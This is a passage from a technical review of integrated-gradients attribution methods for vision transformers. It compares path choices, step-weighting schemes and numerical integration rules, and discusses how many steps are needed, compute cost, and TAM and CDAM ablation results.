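with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The second pixel has no effect when $x_1$ is 0 or 1, and matters only in between. On the straight path, the derivative with respect to the second pixel is $3\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is never negative and averages 1/2. IG therefore gives each pixel 1/2, although changing the second pixel in the actual image would do nothing. More steps only bring the result closer to 1/2. The plain gradient correctly gives the second pixel 0 but gives the first one −2, so neither method describes both pixels well.

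### Changing the path or the weights

SmoothGrad (2017) averages plain gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added, rather than along a path from a baseline. With Gaussian noise, this amounts to blurring the score function slightly before taking its gradient. That suppresses rapid fluctuation but does little about saturation, because the copies all stay near the original image. In the ReLU example, $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 almost never reaches the sloping part, so the average gradient is about 0.0004, compared with 1/2 along the path.

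*Guided Integrated Gradients* proposes Guided IG, which keeps the baseline and the input but chooses a different path between them. At every step, it changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients, for example the lowest 10%, among those that have not yet reached their final brightness. In the two-pixel function, the second pixel has a gradient of 0 while $x_1 = 0$, so it changes first and gets an attribution of 0. The first pixel then changes and gets an attribution of 1, the function's whole change.

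Each choice depends on the previous step, so the steps for one image must run in sequence, whereas ordinary IG can run them in parallel. The path can also reach unusual images. To limit this, the method can require the path to pass through several fixed points on the straight line, but adding more points makes the result more like ordinary IG.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, also change the path, but don't use gradients to choose it. They argue that networks are very sensitive to fine detail, and that the straight path introduces detail and overall structure at the same rate. Their method applies singular value decomposition to the difference between image and baseline, which writes it as a sum of simple components ranked by size. The large components usually correspond to broad shapes and strong contrasts, and the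 small ones to texture and noise.

The path introduces large components first. With the recommended setting, the largest component grows from zero to full strength over the first 40% of the path, a component half that size grows between 30% and 70%, and the smallest ones grow between 60% and 100%. Another setting makes all components grow together, which gives the straight path. Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better scores than existing path methods. They also prove that adding the components in order of size gives the closest possible approximation to the full image difference at each level of complexity. They stress that this doesn't prove the attributions are faithful to the network.

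The remaining two methods keep the straight path but change each pixel's share of a step. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, describe these as shares of the change in score from one step to the next. IG makes each pixel's share roughly proportional to its gradient. Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), which predates their paper, uses the squared gradient. If two pixels have gradients of 3 and 1, their shares are 75% and 25% under IG, and 90% and 10% under IDGI.

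The larger difference between IG and IDGI appears where the score is flat. If two pixels brighten equally and have gradients of 5 and −5, the score does not change, but IG still gives one pixel a positive value and the other a negative value. IDGI splits the change in score equally between these two pixels, so each gets zero. Saturated steps, which contributed only noise in the earlier model, therefore add nothing to IDGI's attributions.

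Squaring discards the sign of the gradient. Every pixel's share then has the same sign as the total change in score at that step, so a pixel that lowered the score while the others raised it still gets positive credit. This would be a serious problem in a picture of an elephant and a zebra, where the zebra's pixels may lower the elephant score.

Entropy-Regularized IG, which Myana and colleagues propose, replaces the squared-gradient shares with

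$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$ and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. For gradients of 3 and 1, the shares are 94% and 6% at $\tau = 3$, the value they found to work well across several models, and 52% and 48% at $\tau = 100$. They prove that a higher temperature makes the shares less sensitive to small changes in the image: the upper limit on this part of the instability falls in proportion to $1/\tau$. If the temperature is too high, all pixels get nearly equal shares and the map is no longer informative.

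### Are less noisy maps more accurate?

Myana and colleagues compared these methods, except Spectral IG, on several networks, including ViT-Base. The path methods used 200 steps and a black baseline, and SmoothGrad used 50 noisy copies of each image. Their noise score is the negative logarithm of the estimated noise variance in the map, so a higher score means less noise. Relative instability is the largest relative change in the map under small random changes to the image, divided by the relative size of those changes.

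| Method (ViT-Base) | Insertion (higher is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) | Noise score (higher is better) | Relative instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.367 | 0.115 | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| Guided IG | 0.493 | 0.037 | 8.0 | 20.3 |
| IG | 0.535 | 0.054 | 7.2 | 20.6 |
| IDGI | 0.692 | 0.007 | 10.2 | 15.9 |
| Entropy-Regularized IG | 0.693 | 0.120 | 19.3 | 4.9 |

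IG has the noisiest maps of the five but a much higher insertion score than SmoothGrad, so a lack of noise does not explain its advantage on this test. One likely reason is that the path reaches unsaturated gradients. Another is that IG multiplies the average gradient by the pixel difference, which SmoothGrad in its usual form does not, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the path.

IDGI uses the same path and gradients as IG but raises the insertion score from 0.535 to 0.692. This fits the idea that IG wastes much of what the path provides by treating flat and informative steps equally. Entropy-Regularized IG adds a negligible 0.001, and Myana and colleagues say that the results of the strongest methods overlap substantially.

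Guided IG has less noise than IG but a lower insertion score, and this also holds on the other two transformers Myana and colleagues tested, EVA-02 and DeiT3. They suggest that avoiding high gradients also discards useful information. The ranking by overlap score is different again, with SmoothGrad second and IDGI last. One probable reason for IDGI's low score is that squaring concentrates credit on a few pixels, so most of the object falls below the threshold.

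The noise score also depends on the scale of the map. As the formula stands, dividing every value by 10 raises the score by 2 without changing the picture, and a completely uniform map would count as free of noise. In the temperature experiments, the noise score kept improving as $\tau$ rose, while insertion and overlap peaked at a middle value of $\tau$. Absolute measures of stability have the same problem. On ViT-Base, the largest absolute change in the map was about 1,500 times smaller for Entropy-Regularized IG than for IG, but the relative measure in the table differs only by a factor of four. Much of the apparent gain in stability may therefore reflect smaller values. Myana and colleagues warn that low noise does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

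### From pixels to attention weights

These experiments all use gradients with respect to pixels, while TAM uses gradients with respect to attention weights. ViT-B/16 has 768 colour values in each patch, and their gradients pass backwards through all 12 blocks. TAM has one gradient per patch and head, which passes only through the rest of the last block, a final normalisation step and the classifier. By the reasoning of Balduzzi and colleagues, TAM's gradients should shatter much less because they pass through fewer layers.

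TAM's gradients can still change considerably along the path. As shown earlier, the gradient for patch $j$ is $w_c\cdot(JV_j)$, and the value vector $V_j$ is computed by eleven blocks from the dimmed image, so it can change considerably as the image brightens. But a layer's output changes continuously with the image, whereas gradients in a ReLU network can jump, so $V_j$ should vary more smoothly than a pixel gradient does. If so, attention gradients have less rapid fluctuation, and what they have is correlated over longer stretches of the path. Averaging would then reduce noise less than it does for pixels.

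AttAttr and Integrated CDAM differ from TAM on this point. In AttAttr, the fluctuation can come only from the layers above the chosen one, but if the chosen layer is early, those layers make up most of the network. Integrated CDAM's path involves only the last block and the classifier, which leaves little depth for gradients to shatter.

Transformer gradients also have systematic faults. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) examine whether multiplying each input and bias term by its gradient recovers the output. This works for ReLU networks but fails when a network multiplies or divides quantities that both depend on the input. For $x \cdot x$, input times gradient gives $2x^2$, twice the output. For $x/x$, it gives 0, although the output is 1. Transformers multiply such quantities in attention and divide them in layer normalisation.

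Integration handles the first case well. The average slope of $x^2$ between 0 and $x$ is $x$, and multiplying by $x$ gives the correct output, $x^2$. It handles division less well. Mehri and colleagues prove that for layer normalisation alone, IG with a zero baseline and any fixed number of steps gives a result that approaches zero as the small constant in the denominator approaches zero. This happens because the output changes only in a tiny region next to the baseline, which the steps miss.

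Their remedy, LibraGrad, changes the backward pass and leaves the network's output alone. It treats the attention weights and the denominators in layer normalisation as constants, so that the gradient flows only through the values and the numerators. On one transformer, leaving out the correction for layer normalisation lowered their deletion score from 71.7 to 49.9, while leaving out the one for attention lowered it to 65.2. (They invert this score, so higher is better.)

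The correction helped more than integration did. On average over seven large models, input times plain gradient had a deletion score of 30.7, IG with 50 steps had 32.1, and input times corrected gradient had 45.1. A random ranking of patches had 25.4. Integration added 1.4 points and required 50 gradients, while the correction added 14.4 points with a single gradient. On ViT-B with ImageNet photographs, the gap was smaller, with scores of 34.4, 35.4 and 38.6 in the same order. Mehri and colleagues also combined integration with other gradient methods and report that LibraGrad improved those methods far more than integration did.

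LibraGrad also improved the 2021 gradient-times-attention method of Chefer and colleagues, raising its average deletion score from 48.7 to 51.5 on the six large models where it applies, and from 58.2 to 61.6 on ViT-B. On the large models, the gain is much smaller than for pixels, which suggests that attention gradients are less distorted. On ViT-B, though, the gain is nearly as large as the 4.2 points for pixels.

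Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, separate the gradient in a way that makes its instability easier to see. They write each layer of a vision transformer as $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, where $L(X)$ is the linear operation that the layer applies to this particular input and $B$ is a constant. In attention, for instance, $L(X)$ contains the attention weights. The derivative then has two parts:

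$$DF = L(X) + \big(DL(X)\big)X.$$

The first part is the operation the layer performs. The second describes how this operation would change if the input changed slightly, and it can be large even when the operation is stable.

A function of one variable shows how large the unstable part of the gradient can be. Let $F(x) = a(x)\,x$ with $a(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The factor $a(x)$ never differs from 1 by more than 1%, but its derivative swings between −10 and 10. At $x = 1$, the plain gradient is about 6.6, while $a(1)$ is about 1.01. The exact average of the gradient from 0 to 1 is also about 1.01, because $F(0) = 0$ and the average slope therefore equals $F(1) = a(1)$. With only one input, exact integration removes the unstable part completely. Averaging 20 evenly spaced gradients instead gives about −0.6, because 20 points are too few for such a fast oscillation. With many inputs, even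 exact integration guarantees only that the attributions add up to the correct total, and it can still divide that total wrongly among the inputs.

DAVE drops the second part of the derivative. It then averages the first part over slightly rotated or shifted copies of the image, moving each result back to the original position, and over copies with added Gaussian noise. The averaging resembles SmoothGrad, but Wróbel and colleagues apply it after removing the unstable part, so less noise is left to average out.

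LibraGrad and DAVE modify the backward pass, so they do not use the network's true gradient. Myana and colleagues caution that such modifications require careful interpretation, so their own method keeps the exact gradient. LibraGrad and DAVE also depend on how one divides a layer into an operation and its input, so they can violate implementation invariance.

These results suggest that averaging helps TAM modestly. Few of the problematic layers lie between the last attention matrix and the classifier, but they include a feed-forward network and at least one normalisation step, so each of the 20 gradients is still somewhat distorted. TAM also does not multiply by the distance travelled, so it lacks the correction that completeness provides in the $x^2$ example.

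A direct test would record TAM's 20 attention gradients for many images and measure how strongly they correlate from step to step, as *Guided Integrated Gradients* did for the pixels of the house finch. The correlation would show whether 20 steps reduce the fluctuation by a factor closer to 4.5 or to 1.3. Comparing the signal at dim and full brightness would separate this noise reduction from the effect of saturation. Yuan and colleagues support their claim with an ablation of the finished maps, which could improve because of reduced noise or because averaging avoids saturation.

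## Replacing the integral by a sum of about twenty gradients

The gradient of a vision transformer along a path has no formula that anyone can integrate exactly, so TAM and AttAttr both use an average of 20 gradients instead. They divide the path into equal steps and take the gradient at the far end of each one. If $g(\alpha)$ is the gradient for one attention weight at point $\alpha$ of the path, then

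$$\int_0^1 g(\alpha)\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m g\!\left(\frac km\right).$$

This is a right-hand Riemann sum with $m$ steps. With $m = 20$, TAM computes its first gradient at 5% brightness and its last at the actual image, so it does not use the gradient at the baseline.

For an image `X` and a class `c`, TAM's weight takes a few lines:

```
total = 0
for k = 1 to m:
    X_k = (k / m) * X                    # scale the image
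    F_c, A = network(X_k)                # forward pass, keeping the last block's attention
    total = total + gradient(F_c, A)     # backward pass to the attention matrix, accumulate
W = ReLU(total / m)                      # divide, then drop negative averages
```

In AttAttr, the loop scales one layer's attention matrices and leaves the input unchanged. The last line multiplies the average gradient by those matrices instead of applying a ReLU.

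### Where the error comes from

The right-hand sum treats the gradient as constant within each step. Let $h = 1/m$ be the length of a step, and suppose that $g$ never changes faster than at a rate $M$. At a distance $t$ before the end of a step, the true gradient then differs from the one in the sum by at most $Mt$. Over the whole step, the error is at most

$$\int_0^h Mt\,dt = \frac{Mh^2}{2}.$$

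The total error over $m$ steps is at most $m \cdot Mh^2/2 = M/(2m)$, so doubling the number of steps halves this bound. If step $k$ has length $h_k$ and the gradient's maximum rate of change within it is $M_k$, the bound becomes $\tfrac12\sum_k M_kh_k^2$. A long step therefore adds more to the bound where the gradient changes quickly than where it is nearly constant.

Other rules place the points differently:

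- The left-hand sum uses the start of each step, so it includes the baseline and leaves out the actual image. It has the same error limit.
- The midpoint rule uses the middle of each step. A steady rise in the gradient then causes no error, because the excess in one half of the step cancels the shortfall in the other.
- The trapezoid rule averages the two ends of each step, which requires $m + 1$ gradients for $m$ steps.
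- Gauss-Legendre quadrature uses unequal spacing and unequal weights, chosen so that $m$ points give the exact integral of any polynomial up to degree $2m - 1$.

For a smooth gradient whose second derivative never exceeds $M_2$, the error is at most $M_2/(24m^2)$ for the midpoint rule and $M_2/(12m^2)$ for the trapezoid rule. Doubling $m$ divides both bounds by four.

The right-hand sum and the trapezoid sum differ by exactly $(g(1) - g(0))/(2m)$, so one extra gradient, computed at the baseline, turns TAM's sum into a trapezoid sum. But that gradient comes from a blank image, where the network's behaviour is least familiar, so the quality of the correction depends on the baseline.

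### Three small tests

The saturated function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from earlier shows the sum's error when the gradient isn't smooth. The true attribution between 0 and 2 is 1. With 20 steps, the right-hand sum takes gradients at $x = 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 2$. If the derivative at the kink counts as 0, the first nine gradients are 1 and the rest are 0, so the sum gives $2 \times 9/20 = 0.90$. It rises to 0.98 with 100 steps and 0.993 with 300.

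The midpoint rule gives exactly 1 with 20 steps only because the kink falls on the boundary between two steps. With 21 steps, it gives 0.95. The table also includes the capped attention weight used to explain AttAttr, which has its kink five sixths of the way along the path, and the smooth function $x^3$ between 0 and 1. The true value is 1 in every column.

| Rule, 20 steps | Saturated ReLU | Capped attention weight | $x^3$ |
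|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.076 |
| Left-hand | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.926 |
| Midpoint | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.999 |
| Trapezoid | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.001 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.000 |

The choice of rule matters a great deal for the smooth function, but no rule is reliably best for the two functions with a kink. A jump in the gradient violates the assumption behind all the error limits above, and the error then depends on where the jump falls within a step. ViT's feed-forward networks use a smooth variant of the ReLU, so their gradients do not jump, but they can still change so quickly between two points 5% of the path apart that the limits for smooth functions are of little use.

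Software libraries mostly use the more refined rules. The *Integrated Gradients* documentation for the PyTorch library Captum lists all five and gives Gauss-Legendre with 50 steps as the default. Seldon's *Integrated Gradients* documentation gives the same rule and number of steps. TensorFlow's tutorial uses the trapezoid rule with 50 steps by default, but 240 for a photograph of a fireboat. Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* page also uses the trapezoid rule, because it is more accurate than a left-hand sum. txv's *TAM* implementation keeps 20 steps as the default.

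Gauss-Legendre points cluster near both ends of the path. With 20 points, six fall in the first fifth, compared with four for the right-hand sum. If an image's class score rises at low brightness, as the fireboat's did, this happens to put more points where the score is rising.

### How many steps are enough?

Sundararajan and colleagues say 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the change in score. For a translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear, they used 100 to 1,000 steps.

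Later measurements make the lower end of that range look optimistic for pixels. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, computed IG for about 40,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with InceptionV3, a convolutional network. They compared the sum of the attributions with the change in score and reported these relative errors:

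| Steps | Equal spacing | Spacing chosen by RiemannOpt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 |

With equal spacing, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error, as expected from the limit $M/(2m)$, and later doublings reduce it by a slightly larger factor. Interpolating between the first two rows gives an error of nearly 0.6 at 20 steps. At 128 steps, the average error is still above the 5% target.

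The number of steps needed depends heavily on the network and on which output is differentiated. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) measured the error for ViT-B/16 in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, using the average ImageNet image as the baseline. With 128 steps, the error for the class "pill bottle" was 1.8% of the change in score. It fell to 0.9% with 256 steps and 0.2% with 512. These are errors in the average over 50 images, so positive and negative errors in single images can cancel. The scores were also logits, which lack the sharp rise and saturation of the final softmax. The figures therefore don't show that a vision transformer needs fewer steps than InceptionV3.

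The number of steps needed varies even more in other work. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains forecasts from graph-based models of the Earth system, accounts for 99.42% of a change in predicted temperature with four steps and 99.99% with 64. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested between 100 and 1,500 steps on language models and settled on 500 for three of them and 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly. No single number of steps suits every network, so using 20 has to be justified for each one.

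### Putting the steps where the gradient changes

The middle of the path often needs far fewer points than its beginning. In *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) found that InceptionV3's probability for one photograph had already reached 0.83 at 25% brightness, compared with 0.89 for the full image. If the points were equally spaced, three quarters of them would cover the remaining change of 0.06.

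The column for RiemannOpt in the table shows what Swain and Singhi gained by moving the points. Their method chooses them once for each network:

1. It takes 200 correctly classified images and computes the gradients at 128 equally spaced points on each path.
2. From the differences between neighbouring points, it estimates how fast the gradient changes at each brightness, averaged over pixels and images.
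3. It searches for the set of points that minimises the error limit $\tfrac12\sum_k M_kh_k^2$.
4. It uses those points for every other image.

With many steps, the best step length is inversely proportional to the square root of the gradient's rate of change. If the gradient changes 16 times as fast in the first fifth of the path as in the rest, the steps there should be a quarter as long, so half of the points belong in that fifth. For 20 points, this spacing lowers the error bound by 36% compared with equal spacing. Each gradient then has to be multiplied by the length of its step, which replaces the division by $m$ in the pseudocode.

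RiemannOpt cut the error at 16 steps from 0.708 to 0.404, but at 128 steps it made almost no difference. The gain was larger for Blur IG, a variant whose path starts from a blurred image instead of a black one. With Blur IG, 16 points chosen by RiemannOpt did about as well as 64 equally spaced ones, with errors of 0.269 and 0.268. Guided IG gained little. Its error with equal spacing was still 0.612 at 128 steps, and Swain and Singhi suggest this is because its path changes with the number and position of the points.

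The best points for one network may not suit another. In InceptionV3, the gradient changed fastest at around 10% brightness, and Swain and Singhi think this early peak reflects training on images with random changes in brightness. A ViT with a different training recipe could have its peak elsewhere. AttAttr's path doesn't involve brightness, so someone would have to measure the rate of change again for each layer.

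Bhat and Raychowdhury choose the spacing separately for each image. They divide the path into up to eight equal intervals, compute the class probability at the boundaries, and give each interval a number of steps proportional to the square root of the change in probability. For the photograph above, suppose there are four intervals and 20 steps, the baseline's probability is near zero, and the remaining 0.06 is spread evenly over the last three intervals. The first interval then gets about 14 steps and the others two each. Bhat and Raychowdhury introduced the square root because without it, the last three intervals would get less than half a step each.

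Their version needed 2.7 to 3.6 times fewer steps than equal spacing for the same error in the total. The boundary calculations added at most 3.2% to the running time because they require no gradients. This method measures the change in the score, whereas the error limit depends on the change in the gradient. The two often occur together, but if the score rises in a straight line, its gradient is constant and one step would be enough, even if the score changes a lot.

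*XU-RS* (2026), a more recent study of language models, also distributes steps unevenly. It used 512 points for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradients, 27.9% of the number needed to use 2,048 points for every baseline. The count excludes earlier runs and diagnostic checks. Nobody ran the full calculation, so the accuracy of the shortcut is unknown.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average of IG over baselines drawn at random along the path equals a single weighted integral along that path, so a Riemann sum can replace the random draws. For smooth networks, the error with $m$ points then falls in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$.

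This method takes fewer steps than random sampling, but the integral it approximates is not ordinary IG. If the baselines are spread evenly along the path, each gradient counts in proportion to $\alpha$. In the saturated ReLU example, the attribution is 0.25 instead of 1, because the calculation compares the final score with its average along the path, 0.75, instead of with the baseline score.

ExactLine calculates the integral exactly for networks built entirely from piecewise linear operations. Swain and Singhi explain that it cannot handle attention or layer normalisation, and that it needs around 14,000 gradients per image for large networks.

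### Can the map settle before the sum does?

Yuan et al. and Hao et al. both set $m$ to 20 and say that this works well in practice, but neither supports the claim with a comparison of step counts. A heat map depends mainly on how the patches compare with each other, so an error of more than 50% in the total, as for pixels in InceptionV3, does not necessarily rule out so few steps.

If every patch's gradient saturated at the same brightness, the right-hand sum would shrink all the attributions by the same factor. This wouldn't change the ranking, or the picture, because plotting rescales the values. Deletion, insertion and the perturbation tests use only the ranking. The segmentation test thresholds the map at 30% of its maximum, so a common factor wouldn't affect it either.

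Patches do not have to saturate together, though. Suppose patch A has a gradient of 12 up to 4% brightness and 0 after that, and patch B has a constant gradient of 0.25. The true averages are 0.48 for A and 0.25 for B. With 20 steps, the first point lies at 5% brightness, so the sum gives A 0 and wrongly ranks B first. With 40 steps, A gets 0.30 and correctly ranks first.

Tests on real networks give mixed evidence on whether about twenty steps are enough. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) attributes a class score to concepts by integrating gradients with respect to a layer's feature maps. In its ablation, the rankings from 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps agree almost perfectly with those from 300 for all the networks covered. This is encouraging for TAM, which also takes gradients inside the network, but the test ranks concepts instead of patches. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compares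 pixel attributions, rather than their ranks, with those from 300 steps on AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and judges 128 steps sufficient.

Liu and colleagues split the output of a small network that reads handwritten digits among the routes that information can take through it. The contributions summed to within 1% of the change in score even at eight steps, the smallest number they tried. The ranking of the 16,384 routes through one hidden unit needed more steps to stabilize. At 64 steps, the strongest routes overlapped by more than 90% with those at 512 steps for the vast majority of images. At eight steps, all of the routes through this unit contributed exactly zero for 179 images, because the unit was inactive at all eight points.

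This result shows that one cannot assume the ranking settles first, but it doesn't show that TAM's map is wrong at 20 steps, because sixteen thousand routes are much harder to rank than 196 patches. The best argument for 20 steps in TAM is probably that gradients with respect to attention should vary more smoothly than pixel gradients, for the reasons given in the discussion of noise. Yuan and colleagues' good scores at $m = 20$ show that the map is useful, but not that it is close to the one the integral would give.

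### The completeness check, and a substitute for TAM

For methods that satisfy completeness, anyone can measure the error in the total without knowing the true attributions. The check compares the sum of the attributions with the change in score:

$$\delta = \left|\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)\right|.$$

The last step of a right-hand sum already gives the score at the image, so the check needs only one more forward pass, at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend increasing $m$ if the two numbers are not close. Captum can return the signed difference along with the attributions.

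This check works for AttAttr one layer at a time, with its zero-attention baseline, and for Integrated CDAM if the sum includes the class token. It would also detect the layer-normalisation problem described earlier, in which the score changes so close to a zero baseline that all the steps miss the change.

A small $\delta$ does not prove that the attributions are right, although a large one proves that some are wrong. If $e_i$ is the error for feature $i$, the check measures $\left|\sum_i e_i\right|$, which is at most the total error $\sum_i |e_i|$ and may be much smaller. We can add a patch C to the example above, with a gradient of −12 up to 4% brightness and 0 afterwards, and let each patch's value go from 0 to 1. The true attributions are then 0.48, 0.25 and −0.48, which add up to 0.25. With 20 steps, the right-hand sum gives 0, 0.25 and 0. The total is exactly correct, but two of the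 three attributions are wrong, and the most important patch gets an attribution of 0.

TAM cannot use the completeness check, because it does not satisfy completeness and its result has no known total to match. The alternative is to double $m$ and see whether the map changes. *GNN-VIEW* does this as well as the completeness check, computing the correlation between the maps with $m$ and $2m$ steps.

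Doubling a right-hand sum from 20 to 40 steps requires only 20 new gradients, because the 20 points of the first run are also every second point of the second. The new points lie halfway between the old ones, so the average of their gradients is the midpoint rule with 20 steps. Comparing $m = 20$ with $m = 40$ therefore also shows whether the choice of rule matters.

For TAM, it is best to compare the averaged gradients before the ReLU and before the multiplication by the traced attention. The traced attention does not depend on $m$, so it could hide a difference between the two runs, as it could in the randomisation tests. Rank correlation and the overlap between the top 10% of patches are again better measures than cosine similarity.

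The 20-step and 40-step runs can agree and still both be wrong. If patch A's gradient were large only up to 2% brightness, both runs would miss it. Running a few images with several hundred steps would give a more reliable reference. Convergence only means that the sum is close to the integral, and the integral itself can contain fluctuation that no number of steps removes.

### What the extra gradients cost

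Each step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to the quantity of interest. For pixels, the backward pass covers the whole network, so 20 steps take about 20 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Bhat and Raychowdhury say that 200 to 1,000 steps are typical and that the explanation takes 50 to 1,000 times as long as a prediction.

TAM takes less compute per step because it needs the gradient only as far back as the last block's attention. The backward pass can stop there, so the 20 forward passes take most of the compute. A program that also requests gradients for the network's earlier layers loses this advantage.

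AttAttr has a separate path for each layer. The layers below the chosen one run only once, but explaining all 12 layers takes 240 partial passes, or roughly as much computation as 130 full forward and 130 full backward passes. Hao and colleagues report about one second for a sequence of 128 tokens with BERT on an Nvidia V100 graphics card. Integrated CDAM's 50 steps take about as much computation as four full passes, because they rerun just the last block and the classifier.

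Running the steps in parallel takes more memory, because a backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. In ViT-B/16, the 144 attention matrices for one image hold about 5.6 million numbers. At four bytes each, that is 22 megabytes, or 450 megabytes for 20 images, before counting other intermediate results. If the backward pass stops in the last block, as it can for TAM, only that block's 12 matrices per image have to stay in memory, or 37 megabytes for all 20 images.

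Libraries limit memory use by splitting the steps into smaller batches. TensorFlow's tutorial processes 32 steps at a time, and Seldon's default batch size is 100. Smaller batches don't change the result, because the program adds the gradients from every batch together.

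## Does the integral improve attention explanations in experiments?

The cleanest test of the integral replaces the averaged gradient with a single gradient and keeps the rest of the method the same. Yuan and colleagues did this for TAM on ViT-B/16 in 2021. The averaged gradient scored better on all seven measures, but the gain was much larger when they compared the maps with object outlines than when they masked important pixels.

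### TAM with one gradient or twenty

The table compares the two versions with two other results from the same paper. Rollout traces attention in nearly the same way as TAM but uses no gradient, so it approximates TAM without class weights. The last column adds early stopping at $l_{\text{end}} = 4$. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that a thresholded map correctly labels as inside or outside the object's outline. Mean average precision (mAP) compares the unthresholded map with the outline.

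| Measure | Better | Rollout | TAM, plain gradient | TAM, averaged gradient | Averaged gradient, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | lower | 16.57 | 13.96 | 13.07 | 12.77 |
| Insertion | higher | 59.47 | 60.63 | 61.92 | 63.23 |
| Positive perturbation | lower | 24.10 | 21.36 | 20.30 | 19.67 |
| Negative perturbation | higher | 57.79 | 57.97 | 59.94 | 61.53 |
| Pixel accuracy | higher | 74.95 | 71.32 | 76.21 | 81.57 |
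| mIoU | higher | 57.17 | 53.08 | 58.54 | 63.37 |
| mAP | higher | 84.76 | 83.06 | 85.29 | 86.30 |

On deletion, where lower is better, the score falls by 3.50 points from rollout to TAM with the averaged gradient, and the plain gradient accounts for 2.61 of those points. On segmentation, the plain gradient lowers mIoU from 57.17 to 53.08, below that of a map that ignores the class, and averaging then raises it to 58.54.

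Noise could explain this pattern. If a random fluctuation makes the gradient of a patch inside the object negative, the ReLU removes that patch, leaving a hole in the map. Deletion depends mostly on the highest-scoring patches, so a few holes hardly affect it. Negative perturbation masks the lowest-scoring patches first, so holes in the object lower accuracy early. On that measure, the plain gradient adds only 0.18 to rollout's score, while averaging adds another 1.97. But saturation could also lower the gradients of relevant patches, and the ablation doesn't separate the two explanations.

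Part of the segmentation gain probably depends on the threshold. Averaging raises pixel accuracy and mIoU by about five points each, and both are computed after thresholding the map at 30% of its maximum. It raises mAP, which uses no threshold, by only 2.23 points.

Yuan and colleagues give a single value for each score, without error bars. Their table does contain what looks like an accidental repeat, however. By their published algorithm, setting $l_{\text{end}}$ to 11 performs no transitions at all, which makes it the same method as the variant they list as having no transitions. The segmentation scores of the two rows agree exactly, but the others do not:

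| Measure | No transitions | $l_{\text{end}} = 11$ | Difference | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 15.91 | 16.24 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Insertion | 57.92 | 57.74 | 0.18 | 1.29 |
| Positive perturbation | 22.37 | 22.58 | 0.21 | 1.06 |
| Negative perturbation | 56.30 | 56.59 | 0.29 | 1.97 |

If the two rows are the same method, repeating a test moves these scores by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The gains from averaging are about three to seven times as large, so they are probably real for this network and these images, though a single repeat is much less informative than error bars would be.

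Early stopping improves segmentation about as much as the integral does, and it reduces computation, whereas the integral adds to it. Early stopping raises mIoU by 4.83 points, compared with 5.46 for averaging. On deletion it adds only 0.30, which is within the discrepancy just described. Yuan and colleagues chose $l_{\text{end}} = 4$ after trying eleven values on the same measures, which favours early stopping a little, but the exact value matters little, since every value from 1 to 5 gives an mIoU above 61.

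The ablation doesn't include a plain gradient with early stopping, the combination that would matter most in practice. If the gains from averaging and early stopping simply added up, this version would reach an mIoU of about 57.9, close to the 58.54 of the averaged gradient without early stopping, and would need one gradient instead of 20. The gains might not add up, since both changes could be removing the same errors.

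The integral did affect how TAM compared with competing methods in 2021. With a plain gradient, TAM would have beaten the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues on only two of the seven measures, deletion and insertion. With the averaged gradient, it beat that method on five, and adding early stopping raised this to all seven.

These comparisons are now five years old. The lead also depended on the network. Yuan and colleagues tested the early-stopped version of TAM on three more vision transformers, using deletion, insertion and the segmentation measures. Its lead in mIoU over the 2020 method ranged from 1.08 points on DeiT-B to 9.67 on ViT-L, a larger model with 24 blocks. On DeiT-B, TAM had lower pixel accuracy than the 2020 method, at 75.89 against 80.09. They ran the ablation only on ViT-B/16, so it is unknown how much of the lead on the other networks came from the integral.

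### CDAM against added noise

The TAM ablation compares 20 gradients with one, so it can't show whether the path from the baseline matters or whether any average of 20 gradients would have done as well. The CDAM experiments come closer to separating these possibilities, because Brocki and colleagues tested a third variant, Smooth CDAM, which adds small random noise to the tokens entering the last block and averages the resulting maps, as SmoothGrad does for pixels. Smooth and Integrated CDAM both average over 50 points.

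The network was a small vision transformer with patches of 8 × 8 pixels, trained without labels by a method called DINO. Brocki and colleagues froze it and trained a linear classifier on top, which reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet. They used 1,000 random validation images and another 1,000 that each contain several objects, and masked pixels by blurring them heavily. Their measures were:

- Fidelity compares two curves of the class logit, one from blurring the least important pixels first and one from blurring the most important first. The score is the area between them.
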